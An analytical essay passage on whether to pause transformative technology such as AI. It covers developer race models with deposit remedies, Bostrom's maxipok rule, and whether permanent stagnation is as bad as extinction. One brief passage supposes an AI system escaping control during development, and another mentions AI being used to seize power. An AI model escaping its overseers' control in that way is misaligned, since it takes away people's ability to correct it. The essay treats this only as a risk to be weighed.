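The argument also depends on what a pause would stop. Gans is responding partly to a 2023 open letter, which he treats as a call to pause adoption. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but it didn't ask anyone to stop using existing systems. People could have kept learning from those systems during the pause and would have missed only what they could learn from the stronger ones.

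Learning by doing can also be a reason for restraint. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even climate sceptics should want to cut emissions, because the cuts would help show what causes warming.

### Rivals who will not wait

A company may have little reason to wait even when society has a strong one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too early because each bears only part of the damage it may cause. The government could correct this by taxing use at a rate equal to the expected damage that the company doesn't bear. It could also keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time. But the model doesn't include a race to be first, in which a company that waits may lose the prize.

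*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies option theory to such a race when a failure harms everyone. In earlier models of research races, a company that failed lost only its own investment, and the fear of that loss could lead rivals to hold back together.

He considers two developers. A safe launch is worth *V* to whoever launches first and nothing to the other. Launching costs *I* and is safe with probability π. If there is a disaster, each developer loses *D*, whoever caused it.

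| Developer | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The one that launches first | π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* |
| The other one | −(1 − π)*D* |

The difference is π*V* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*. Each developer therefore prefers to launch first whenever the prize is worth more than *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a worse war gives it a stronger reason not to strike first.

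Suppose that a launch has a 0.7 chance of being safe and costs 7, and that a disaster would cost each developer 200. The prize then has to reach these values:

- 10 for a developer to prefer launching first to being second
- about 96 for a developer to gain from launching, compared with a world in which nobody launches
- about 181 for the two developers to gain in total

Tan calls the range between 10 and 96 the "suicide region". A developer whose prize falls in this range expects to lose by launching, but launches anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival launches first. If each developer would instead lose 400 in a disaster, the region grows to between 10 and 181.

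A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. Suppose it believes its own launch has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60% chance. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200 for it, launching first reduces its expected loss by 20. That is more than the launch costs, so it would launch even if the prize were worthless. This motive grows with the severity of the disaster, and both developers may have it. Tan concludes that a limited accident that made everyone more afraid of a disaster would not by itself slow the race.

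This conclusion depends on a strong assumption. The second developer's payoff in the table is what it gets if its rival launches anyway, with the same chance of disaster. But the rival might also wait. Suppose a developer is ahead, and puts the chance that its rival will launch while it waits for the truth at *r*. If the rival holds back, the developer keeps its lead. With the payoffs of the original technology example, and no separate launch cost, waiting is worth:

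(1 − *r*) × 70 − *r* × 60 − 5 = 65 − 130*r*

Launching now is worth 10, so the developer should wait if *r*, the chance that the rival launches, is below about 42 per cent. If the disaster were ten times worse, the developer should wait if *r* were below about 89 per cent. The size of the disaster does not affect the decision only when the rival is certain to launch.

Restraint is more feasible in a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can keep to safe development if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, while in his the rival is already racing. His equations can't show whether real developers are already racing, because that depends on their intentions. Tan also compares the payoffs only at the moment of launch. He doesn't estimate the value of the option to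 wait, which he leaves to later research.

His main remedy is to make the developer that launches pay for the risk. Before launching, a developer would have to deposit money with an independent body, and it would lose the deposit if it launched without a safety certificate. Only the developer that launches would bear this cost, so the cost would affect its decision whether to launch. Collecting the money in advance matters because nobody would be left to pay or collect it after an existential disaster.

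In Tan's equations, the deposit has to be 2*D*, twice the loss to each developer, to stop developers from launching too early. In the example, that is 400, which raises the prize needed for a launch from 10 to 181. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit twice as large as the loss from global ruin. But a smaller deposit would still help, and one of 100 would raise the prize needed to about 53.

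In the equations, however, a developer loses the deposit only if the technology fails, whereas under the scheme it would lose the deposit for any launch without a certificate. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 120 would be enough in the example instead of 400. That is still far too much if *D* is the cost of a global catastrophe.

Tan also suggests sharing the prize, since developers rush largely because the loser gets nothing. With the same numbers, guaranteeing the loser about 47 per cent of the prize would remove the incentive to launch too early.

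Waiting is still valuable to society. If both developers wait, people can learn whether the technology is dangerous before anyone launches it, and in the original example that is still worth 65 against 10. Which developer wins the prize matters a great deal to the developers, but little to society if they are equally careful. However, a developer can't stop its rival from launching, so it can't secure the benefit of waiting by itself.

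A government, or several acting together, can secure that benefit if their authority covers every developer. Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would work, because they leave the rewards for launching first unchanged. A country that pauses alone is in much the same position as a company that does. With the payoffs above, a leading country should pause to learn more only if it puts the chance of a foreign launch during the pause below about 42 per cent.

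## How does maxipok rank a launch, a pause and a permanent halt?

The case for a pause depends heavily on how bad permanent stagnation would be, and users of the economic models must choose that value themselves. Maxipok sets it by treating a permanent halt as equal to extinction. It treats a temporary halt as almost no loss, even if it lasts for centuries. Both results rest on an argument about delay from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

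### The cost of delay

With very advanced technology, a huge number of people could live happily in the reachable part of the universe. Bostrom argues that each year without that technology is an extremely large loss, because those lives go unlived. He still concludes that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should try to make technology safer rather than speed it up, because the probability that humanity will eventually settle the universe matters far more than how soon it does.

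The reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Bostrom estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. As a rough illustration, if the future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly, a ten-million-year delay loses 1 per cent of that value. Losing that much for certain is about as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of losing everything.

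The same arithmetic gives the cost of other halts:

| How long the halt lasts | Share of the future's value lost through delay alone |
|---|---|
| 10 years | One part in 100 million |
| 100 years | One part in 10 million |
| 10 million years | 1 per cent |
| For ever | Almost all of it |

These shares are illustrative, and they probably overstate how much value is lost in halts that eventually end. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom points out that a newly mature civilization would start with one planet and its surroundings and could not expand faster than light. It would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually use, so most of the value would come late. On this timescale, he calls a delay of several million years "brief".

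A century-long pause would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than one part in ten million, provided that it ended and did no other harm. The loss grows gradually with the length of the halt, and a halt of 500 million years would lose half of a billion-year future, but nobody is proposing one that long. The halts that people might impose either end while the loss is still tiny or never end. Two bans with identical wording could belong in the second and last rows of the table only because one of them was eventually repealed.

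Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence, which often recommends only short delays, doesn't contradict this. It counts only people now alive, and it cites the 2003 paper for the result that very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they lower existential risk. Bostrom had planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence on that view too, but he set the work aside and says he may never do it. In a discussion of the 2026 paper, he said he would not argue that its person-affecting stance is correct.

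### What the rule recommends

Bostrom calls any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe an "OK outcome", and maxipok ranks options only by their chance of leading to one. The ranking does not depend on how long people wait, how well they live in the meantime, or how good the future is beyond being OK.

Bostrom means maxipok for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. He says it is not absolutely valid, because morality has aims other than preventing existential catastrophe. It is mainly useful for setting priorities. He thinks altruism is too scarce to use on projects that do much less good than reducing existential risk.

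Maxipok also differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, because it takes account of how likely each catastrophe is. Humanity could die out after a launch or, from some other cause, during a pause, so maximin gives little help in choosing between them. Bostrom rejects maximin because nobody can remove existential risk completely. People who followed the rule would have to act as if extinction were coming whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time they had left.

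If humanity can't reach technological maturity without the technology, a halt that is certain to be permanent has no chance of an OK outcome. Maxipok therefore ranks it below any launch that might succeed, including one with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone. Many people will take this as a sign that stagnation doesn't belong in the same category as extinction, but maxipok assumes, as a value judgement, that it does.

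If humanity could reach maturity by another route, a permanent ban could easily be the best option.

Maxipok also treats a launch and a permanent halt as equal if the launch is certain to fail, because neither then has any chance of an OK outcome. Yet almost anyone would prefer a peaceful halt to extinction. Bostrom leaves room for that preference, noting that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. But people need more than maxipok to judge which catastrophe is worse.

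### When a pause beats a launch

A pause may end in any of these ways, so its rank depends on how likely each one is. Bostrom doesn't give a formula for this. The one below is a simple application of his rule, and the numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. It uses four probabilities:

- *p*<sub>0</sub> is the transition risk now, meaning the one-off chance that launching the technology today causes an existential catastrophe.
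- *p*<sub>1</sub> is the transition risk after the pause.
- *b* is the chance that something else causes an existential catastrophe during the pause.
- *q* is the chance that the pause hardens into a permanent halt, if humanity survives that long.

Launching now has a 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub> chance of an OK outcome. For a pause to lead to one, humanity has to survive the pause, somebody has to lift it, and the launch has to go well. Pausing is better when:

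(1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) > 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>

*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / [(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)]

| Transition risk now | Transition risk after the pause | Other risk during the pause | Pausing is better if the chance of hardening is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1% | about 21% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | about 4% |
| 30% | 10% | 9.5% | about 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% | (launching now is always better) |
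| 95% | 50% | 1% | about 90% |

In the first row, the chance of an OK outcome is 70 per cent for launching now and about 89 per cent for a pause that is certain to end, so a pause can have a considerable chance of hardening and still be better than launching. In the second row, the chances are 90 and about 94 per cent, so even a small chance of hardening cancels the benefit. When all four probabilities are small, a pause is better if it lowers the transition risk by more than *b* + *q*.

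The third and fourth rows show a longer pause that makes the launch no safer than the shorter one does. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Bostrom notes that this adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century. At the same rate, the 1 per cent in the other rows corresponds to a pause of about ten years. If a century of waiting only cut the transition risk from 10 to 5 per cent, humanity would do better to launch at once, even if it were certain to lift the pause.

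McAleese (2022) describes the same trade-off for superintelligence in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Delay gives people more time to make superintelligence safe, but a safe superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is low. So *b* should include only the risk that a successful launch would have removed, since humanity faces the rest whether or not it pauses.

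A pause could also make the launch more dangerous. McAleese mentions war and a hardware overhang, which builds up if chips keep improving while AI development is on hold. Developers could advance very suddenly when the pause ended. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is higher than *p*<sub>0</sub>, launching now is better whatever the chance of hardening.

The formula also sets an upper limit on the acceptable risk of hardening. Even a pause that carried no other risk and made the technology perfectly safe would be better than launching only if *q* were lower than *p*<sub>0</sub>. Someone who thinks a launch today has a 3 per cent chance of disaster should therefore reject any pause with a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent, however much safety it would bring. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect almost certain disaster, are closer to the last row of the table and could accept a pause that would probably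 never end. So people can agree about how likely a pause is to harden and still disagree about whether to pause.

The same test applies to existing arguments for a pause. One informal calculation gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance if people delay it until 2100. Even after a small deduction for the 66 years of delay, the pause comes out much better. But this assumes that the pause is certain to end. On these numbers, pausing is better if the chance of losing the future during the pause, through hardening or some other catastrophe, is below about 29 per cent. If other catastrophes have a 0.1 per cent chance each year, they account for about 6 per cent over the 66 years, and the highest acceptable chance of hardening is about 24 per cent. The argument therefore holds even if the chance of hardening is fairly large, but anyone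 making it needs some reason to think the chance isn't larger than that.

### Keeping options alive

In the "Keeping our options alive" section of the 2013 paper, Bostrom also argues that humanity should keep its options open, but he starts from uncertainty about morality instead of uncertainty about a technology. People may be confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, they should try to preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability.

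He would like humanity to reach a state in which:

- people know more and have better judgement, so that they can predict what each option would lead to
- they are much better at solving problems that need worldwide cooperation
- they have far more technology and physical resources
- their values have not become corrupted along the way, and have improved if possible.

This gives a reason to wait before making decisions that would permanently settle the future. But it is a weak defence of a permanent halt, because people in a stagnant world would lack most of the abilities on the list. To keep the option of not launching, they would have to give up almost all their other options.

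Bostrom says that the shortest path to this state may not be the best one, and that gaining some technologies before we have enough insight and coordination might always be fatal. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Sooner or later someone may draw a black ball, a technology that lets almost anyone cause enormous destruction and against which there is no defence. Nuclear weapons might have been like this if they didn't require rare and expensive material. A pause that gave people time to improve their coordination could therefore be part of the safest path.

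He compares humanity to a rocket in flight to illustrate the difference between a sustainable state and a sustainable trajectory. A rocket can stay on the launch pad for a long time, though wind and weather will eventually destroy it, and a rocket in space can coast for a very long time. A rocket between the two is burning fuel that will soon run out, and hovering only postpones the crash. The crew do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity, even though this makes their position less sustainable in the short run.

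Bostrom argues that humanity should likewise look for the trajectory with the best chance of reaching maturity safely, even if that means passing through unsustainable conditions. In the standard model of wild land, the land can stay wild indefinitely while the government learns, but the rocket can't stay where it is in flight.

The analogy is a good argument against hovering until the fuel runs out, but it doesn't show that a short delay is a mistake. The fuel stands for the time humanity can expect to survive its other risks, and nobody knows how much of that time is left. Bostrom notes that the two cases differ because engineers know how to work out the best rate of fuel consumption, while nobody knows how to minimize existential risk.

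### Futures between good and ruined

Maxipok treats every OK outcome as equally good. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that this can lead to harmful choices. They imagine that terrorists have biological weapons capable of killing everyone, and that governments can remove the danger by forming a strong world government. This would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

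To compare the options, they divide the effect of an action into two parts. Its existential impact comes from changing the chance of existential catastrophe, and its trajectory impact comes from changing how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe. If a future without the world government is worth 100, provided that humanity survives, the effects are:

| | Without the world government | With it | Change |
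|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 99% | 100% | existential impact: +1 |
| Value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe | 100 | 95 | trajectory impact: −5 |
| Expected value | 99 | 95 | −4 |

Maxipok recommends the world government because it considers only the first row.

A pause could have the same problem. Let *K* be the average value of a future that avoids catastrophe after a pause, compared with one that avoids it after an immediate launch. If the pause makes these futures 5 per cent worse, *K* is 0.95. Again as an illustration, pausing now has the higher expected value when:

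*K* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) > 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>

With *b* at 1 per cent, the highest acceptable chances of hardening are:

| Change in transition risk | Pause makes good futures 5% worse | No effect | Pause makes good futures 5% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 10% | about 17% | about 21% | about 25% |
| From 10% to 5% | (launching now is always better) | about 4% | about 9% |

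Suppose a pause is certain to end and lowers the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Maxipok supports the pause because it raises the chance of an OK outcome by about four percentage points. But if the pause also makes good futures 5 per cent worse, it slightly lowers the expected value of the future.

Several of the dangers that Bostrom lists in his 2026 paper could have this effect. Governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce a pause, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. If they exempted military projects, a few people might gain control of the most advanced AI and use it to seize power. If only the more cooperative countries stopped, less scrupulous ones might be ahead when development resumed.

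A pause could also improve the future. MacAskill and Assadi suggest international agreements to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one way to give humanity more time to deliberate. They also want major treaties to require explicit reauthorization, so that governments must decide whether to keep them. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, recommends postponing some irreversible decisions and speeding up others, depending on how the timing would change the way people make them.

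MacAskill and Assadi's argument makes the difference between a temporary halt and a permanent one less sharp. They give the example of a dictator who at first has enough power to rule for only ten years. He uses that time to find ways of ruling for another 20, and by then AGI can keep him in power indefinitely. A pause might likewise end on schedule but have permanent effects by changing who is in charge when it ends. By the earlier arithmetic, a century-long pause loses one ten-millionth of the future's value through delay. If the pause also made the future 0.1 per cent worse, that loss would be ten thousand times as large.

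They think some values, institutions or divisions of power are at least as likely to become effectively permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. AGI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and check stored versions to make sure their goals haven't changed. If groups settle different star systems, each may be able to defend its territory even against a much stronger attacker, so the first division of space could last.

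### What defenders of maxipok can answer

Defenders of maxipok can reply that the worst of these outcomes already count as existential catastrophes. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, made a similar objection to Bostrom, arguing that people should try to improve the world's long-term path in general, not only prevent catastrophes. In a reply printed with the essay, Bostrom said that becoming permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" is itself an existential catastrophe. A pause that led to an unshakeable tyranny would therefore be a failure under maxipok. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* went further, suggesting that most lasting changes of this kind would leave less than a tenth of the value the future could otherwise have had. If so, few would fall between OK outcomes and catastrophes. But a permanent loss of 5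 per cent is not a catastrophe by this standard, so the reply doesn't deal with the world government example.

For that, defenders need MacAskill and Assadi's Dichotomy, the claim that almost all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless, and nothing people do can lead to one in between. Bostrom suggested one reason to believe something like it, which is that many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best possible path. In that case, if a pause left people with slightly worse values, they would correct them later, and *K* would stay close to 1.

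MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this would happen reliably. An immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Even in a free society, people might spend most of their resources on mistaken ideals.

They also consider two other defences. The first is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. They reply that there is no similar limit on how bad a future can be, so some futures would still be much worse than others. The second is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that any civilization that doesn't choose them is worth almost nothing by comparison. They are undecided about this claim, but think it would not be enough even if true, because different groups may control different parts of space and only some may use their resources well. The total value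 could then be anywhere between worthless and ideal, depending on how much each group controls.

Someone could instead defend a focus on catastrophe by claiming that nothing else has permanent effects, because even wars and dictatorships eventually stop mattering. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support the narrower rule of maximizing the chance that civilization survives. The claim would also undermine the main argument against pausing. If the influence of dictatorships always fades, the influence of a ban on a technology should too, so a pause would be very unlikely to become permanent.

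Bostrom's best answer is probably that he only ever offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. He agreed with Beckstead that if there are many plausible futures between very good and very bad, the concept of existential risk is less useful and a more complicated calculation is needed. He also accepted that global values and coordination might affect the long-term future by degrees. But he warned that making a principle less informative can make it more certain to be correct, until it amounts to "do what is best". MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stricter version of maxipok, on which the best options in the most important decisions must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk.

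In the examples above, maxipok is a good enough rule of thumb when a pause greatly reduces a large risk. If a pause lowers the transition risk from 30 to 10 per cent and has a 10 per cent chance of hardening into a permanent halt, pausing is better even if it makes good futures 5 per cent worse. If it lowers the risk from 10 to 5 per cent and has a 2 per cent chance of hardening, maxipok still favours the pause, but launching is better if the pause makes good futures 5 per cent worse.

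## Is lasting stagnation as bad as extinction?

Maxipok treats permanent stagnation and extinction as equally bad. The main argument for this comes from the total view, and it is largely arithmetic.

If a life lasts about 100 years, the earlier figure of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years comes to 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans across the reachable universe comes to 10<sup>32</sup>. A plateau on Earth therefore preserves roughly one part in 10<sup>16</sup> of the possible total. Extinction preserves none, but the difference between the two is tiny compared with what is lost in either case.

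Bostrom's estimate assumes that one planet for every 1,000 stars could support a billion people for a billion years. He accepts that this is debatable, but changing the estimate by a few powers of ten hardly affects the conclusion. If minds could run on computers, his estimate rises to 10<sup>52</sup> lives, and the plateau would keep one part in 10<sup>36</sup> of them. William MacAskill made a more modest comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, saying that humanity could last for hundreds of millions of years on Earth, or hundreds of trillions if it settles other star systems. The second future would be about a million times as long, even before counting any population growth.

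Doubt that people will ever settle other star systems has to be extreme to change the ranking. With only a one-in-a-million chance that Bostrom's lower estimate is right, the future would still contain 10<sup>28</sup> years of life on average, ten billion times as many as the plateau. If people can't settle other star systems, the plateau would contain about as many lives as a mature civilization on Earth, though the mature one might be happier.

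Like maxipok, the total view can therefore favour a launch that would almost certainly kill everyone over a guaranteed plateau, even if the chance of settling the universe is only one in a trillion. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and Bostrom concedes that very small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value. The plateau is close to extinction only when measured as a share of the value the future could have had. It would contain more than a million lives for every person alive today, so the total view strongly favours it if extinction is the only alternative.

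### Does lost potential matter?

People who think lasting stagnation is as bad as extinction usually believe that losing humanity's potential is terrible, even if nobody alive notices, and that people need mature technology to realise that potential. Critics may reject either belief.

On a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, the size of the universe is irrelevant. Extinction would take all the years they have left, while stagnation would take only the extra years and better health that new technology might have given them. Suppose they have 40 years left on average. If technology would have added another 40, stagnation would take half the years they could have had. If it would have let them live another 1,000 years in total, stagnation would take 96 per cent. Bostrom thinks people in a mature civilization could have potentially unlimited life spans. Someone with this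 view can therefore think stagnation nearly as bad as extinction only if they expect technology to lengthen lives enormously.

A wider person-affecting view also counts future people who will exist whatever we choose. A commenter on H.F.'s Effective Altruism Forum post suggested that there could be so many of these people that their interests would dominate on this view too. That seems doubtful for a long halt, because it would change who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone born under the halt would also have been born without it.

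Other critics doubt that extra people make the world better. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, gives the example of a world of 100 people with a happiness of 100 each, or 10,000 in total. On the total view, a world of 1,000 people with a happiness of 11 each would be better, because its total is 11,000. The reviewers think "bigger is better" has deeply unsavoury implications. James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites as a dissenter, has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, provided it isn't too soon. On his view, extinction next year could be a disaster even though a long plateau would not be.

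Other positions fall in between. For illustration, suppose each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of value. The plateau has 10<sup>16</sup> of a possible 10<sup>32</sup> lives, so it would keep half the possible value.

Bostrom replies that people need not be utilitarians to care about existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes a more just society, the search for knowledge, the arts and the lives of our grandchildren. Bostrom also suggests that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and argues that if killing a small group is wrong, killing everybody must be too.

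These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but much weaker reasons to prevent stagnation. People in a stagnant society could still raise children, make their society fairer and hand on their traditions. They would lose part of the search for knowledge, and perhaps many future medical advances, but most of Adams's project could continue. The claim that stagnation is about as bad as extinction therefore relies much more on the total view than the claim that extinction is terrible. *Democratising Risk* argues that definitions of existential risk based on lost value tie the field to one group's values. It recommends studying the risks separately from the questions of whether extinction is bad and which forms of society are good.

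### Do people need the technology?

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of a society that has stopped growing in *The Principles of Political Economy*. Earlier economists had dreaded the stationary state, in which capital and population no longer increase. Adam Smith assumed that most people would be poor in it. Mill thought it would be "a very considerable improvement" on the society he knew, in which people trampled and elbowed each other to get ahead. He wanted well-paid workers, limits on inheritance and enough leisure for everyone to cultivate "the graces of life". He thought the most populous countries already had enough people for cooperation and good company, and saw very little reason to want more, even if there was food for them. He also valued solitude and wild land, which further growth would destroy.

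Mill therefore denied that a larger population makes a better world, an assumption behind the total view's enormous numbers. But he did not defend technological stagnation. He expected moral and social progress to continue, and thought people might improve their industrial methods as successfully as before, using the improvements to shorten the working day instead of to accumulate wealth. Such a society could reach technological maturity. Mill even preferred the struggle for riches to letting people's energies "rust and stagnate" before they had learned to want better things.

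The environmental writer Bill McKibben comes closer to defending a permanent halt. In his 2003 book *Enough*, he argues that people in rich countries already have the technology they need for a good life and should refuse technologies that would remake human beings. He mainly opposes genetically engineering children. He fears that people whose parents had chosen their talents couldn't regard their achievements as their own. He doesn't object to ordinary medicine, or to gene therapy for people who are already ill.

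McKibben cares about humanity's future, but thinks some of the abilities of a mature civilization would ruin it. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that permanently losing any chance to transform human biology might be an existential catastrophe. Counting future lives can't settle their disagreement about what humanity's potential consists of.

H.F.'s post defends a similar future, in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years, never develop AGI, and die within about a century of being born. H.F. asks why people can't accept this, given that the surest way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it. In January 2024, H.F. added that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic, but did not change their mind about whether such a life would be good.

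Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, take a less radical position. They would ban superintelligence for a very long time while other research continued more slowly, with help from narrower AI systems. They accept that humanity's potential matters and that realising it requires advanced technology, but they deny that it requires superintelligence. If they are right, their ban wouldn't cause permanent stagnation, but it might if large parts of science are out of reach without superintelligence. The ban would also become harder to enforce, because progress in other fields would make superintelligence easier to build, and governments would need ever stricter controls to prevent it.

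### How long would a plateau last?

The discussion so far has assumed that the plateau lasts a billion years. A stagnant society would be unlikely to survive nearly that long at anything like today's level of risk. The table assumes a constant yearly chance of extinction and a population of one billion.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Average time until extinction | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Average number of lives |
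|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | about 1 in 22,000 | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 37% | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 years | 99% | about 10<sup>13</sup> |

The first row uses the *Stern Review*'s assumption. The last uses an upper limit on the risk from natural causes, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) takes from research on natural disasters and the survival of other mammals. The plateau would contain about a thousandth of the original calculation's 10<sup>16</sup> lives at that limit, and a millionth at today's assumed level of risk.

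MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future*, but he fears a stagnation that nobody chooses. As Eric Schliesser explains in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), MacAskill expects innovation to become harder and birth rates to fall as countries grow richer. The world could then run short of researchers just when each discovery takes more of them. It might be stuck with weapons that can kill everyone and no good defences against them. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. A society stuck with 1920s technology, for example, would have had to keep burning fossil fuels.

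The argument is strongest if progress stops at an especially dangerous level. A society that stopped before inventing engineered pathogens would face fewer threats than one that stopped just afterwards. People could also make a stagnant world safer without new technology, by getting rid of nuclear weapons or settling the disputes that lead to war. Mill pointed out that institutions can improve while an economy stands still. Assuming that the yearly risk stays constant therefore involves an assumption about politics as well as technology.

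Progress may not make the world safer either. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction *r* in every century and each century is equally valuable. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. With a 20 per cent risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. Even if the value of each century grew with the square of its distance from now, the future would be worth just 180. If the risk stays that high whether or not technology advances, humanity will almost certainly die out long before it settles the universe, so it loses comparatively little by stagnating.

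A person who thinks the risk is high now can keep the astronomical figures only by believing that the risk will later become very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in each of the next two centuries and 0.01 per cent per century after that. The future is then worth about 6,400 centuries, compared with four for a society whose risk stays at 20 per cent per century for ever. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis has little support. But without it, people who think today's risks are high can't easily claim that stagnation would lose an astronomical future.

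### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect a time of perils. Their basic model has no policy in it:

1. The yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is.
2. If technology keeps improving, humanity passes through each level once. The risk it runs there is the yearly risk multiplied by the years it spends there.
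3. Adding up these amounts for all levels gives cumulative risk, *X*. The chance of never having a catastrophe is e<sup>−*X*</sup>.
4. If every technology advances faster, humanity spends less time at each level, so *X* falls.

In this model, stopping at any level with some risk makes *X* infinite and catastrophe eventually certain, even if the next few levels are more dangerous. If people must cross the peak of risk eventually and waiting doesn't lower it, a higher peak is a stronger reason to hurry, although a reader in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that hurrying stops making sense if the peak is high enough. But the main purpose of a pause is to lower the peak.

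The basic model gives no reason to expect risk ever to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. At first, people are poor enough that the planner gives up nothing, and risk rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption for safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. Some economists have found a similar pattern in models of pollution.

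The main simulation starts in 1949, when two superpowers first had nuclear weapons. In the simulation, the yearly risk is now 0.1 per cent and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A ten-year jump in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of the loss from halting all technological development. The table assumes that the yearly risk stays at 0.1 per cent during the halt, and that development then continues as it would have without the halt.

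| Length of the halt | Chance of long-term survival |
|---|---|
| No halt | 65% |
| 10 years | about 64% |
| 100 years | about 59% |
| 1,000 years | about 24% |
| For ever | 0% |

A ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of surviving what came afterwards by slightly more than 1%. Aschenbrenner warned in the 2020 version of the argument, which he wrote alone, that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. In the later simulation, a ten-year halt makes only a small difference, while a thousand-year halt does most of the damage of a permanent one. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the research, concludes that a technological pause "merely increases exposure time", which is true only if the pause makes nothing safer.

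### Assumptions that reverse the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on all technologies speeding up or slowing down together. They point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the overall pace of research. A ban on one dangerous technology is also selective, so their model doesn't show that such a ban would raise the total risk. The model becomes more relevant the more a ban slows other technologies.

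The result can also reverse if safety measures improve with time and not with technology. A treaty that takes governments 20 years to negotiate, for example, will not be finished sooner because a laboratory works faster. In one of their examples, each advance makes the world riskier, while laws and safety tools improve at a fixed pace. If technology grows slowly enough, cumulative risk is finite and humanity has some chance of surviving, about 14 per cent with one choice of numbers that fits the example. If technology grows fast enough to outpace the safety measures, catastrophe is certain.

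Another assumption is that danger comes from having a technology. It may instead come from developing it, as with an AI system that either escapes control when people first build it or never does. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calls the first danger state hazard and the second step hazard. State hazard builds up with each month spent at a given level of technology, while step hazard depends on how far people advance. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

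If all the danger came from developing new technologies, complete stagnation would be the safest path. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, as in the "Russian roulette" model of the economist Charles Jones, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if running them simultaneously makes each one more dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk, unless it also prompts enough extra spending on safety.

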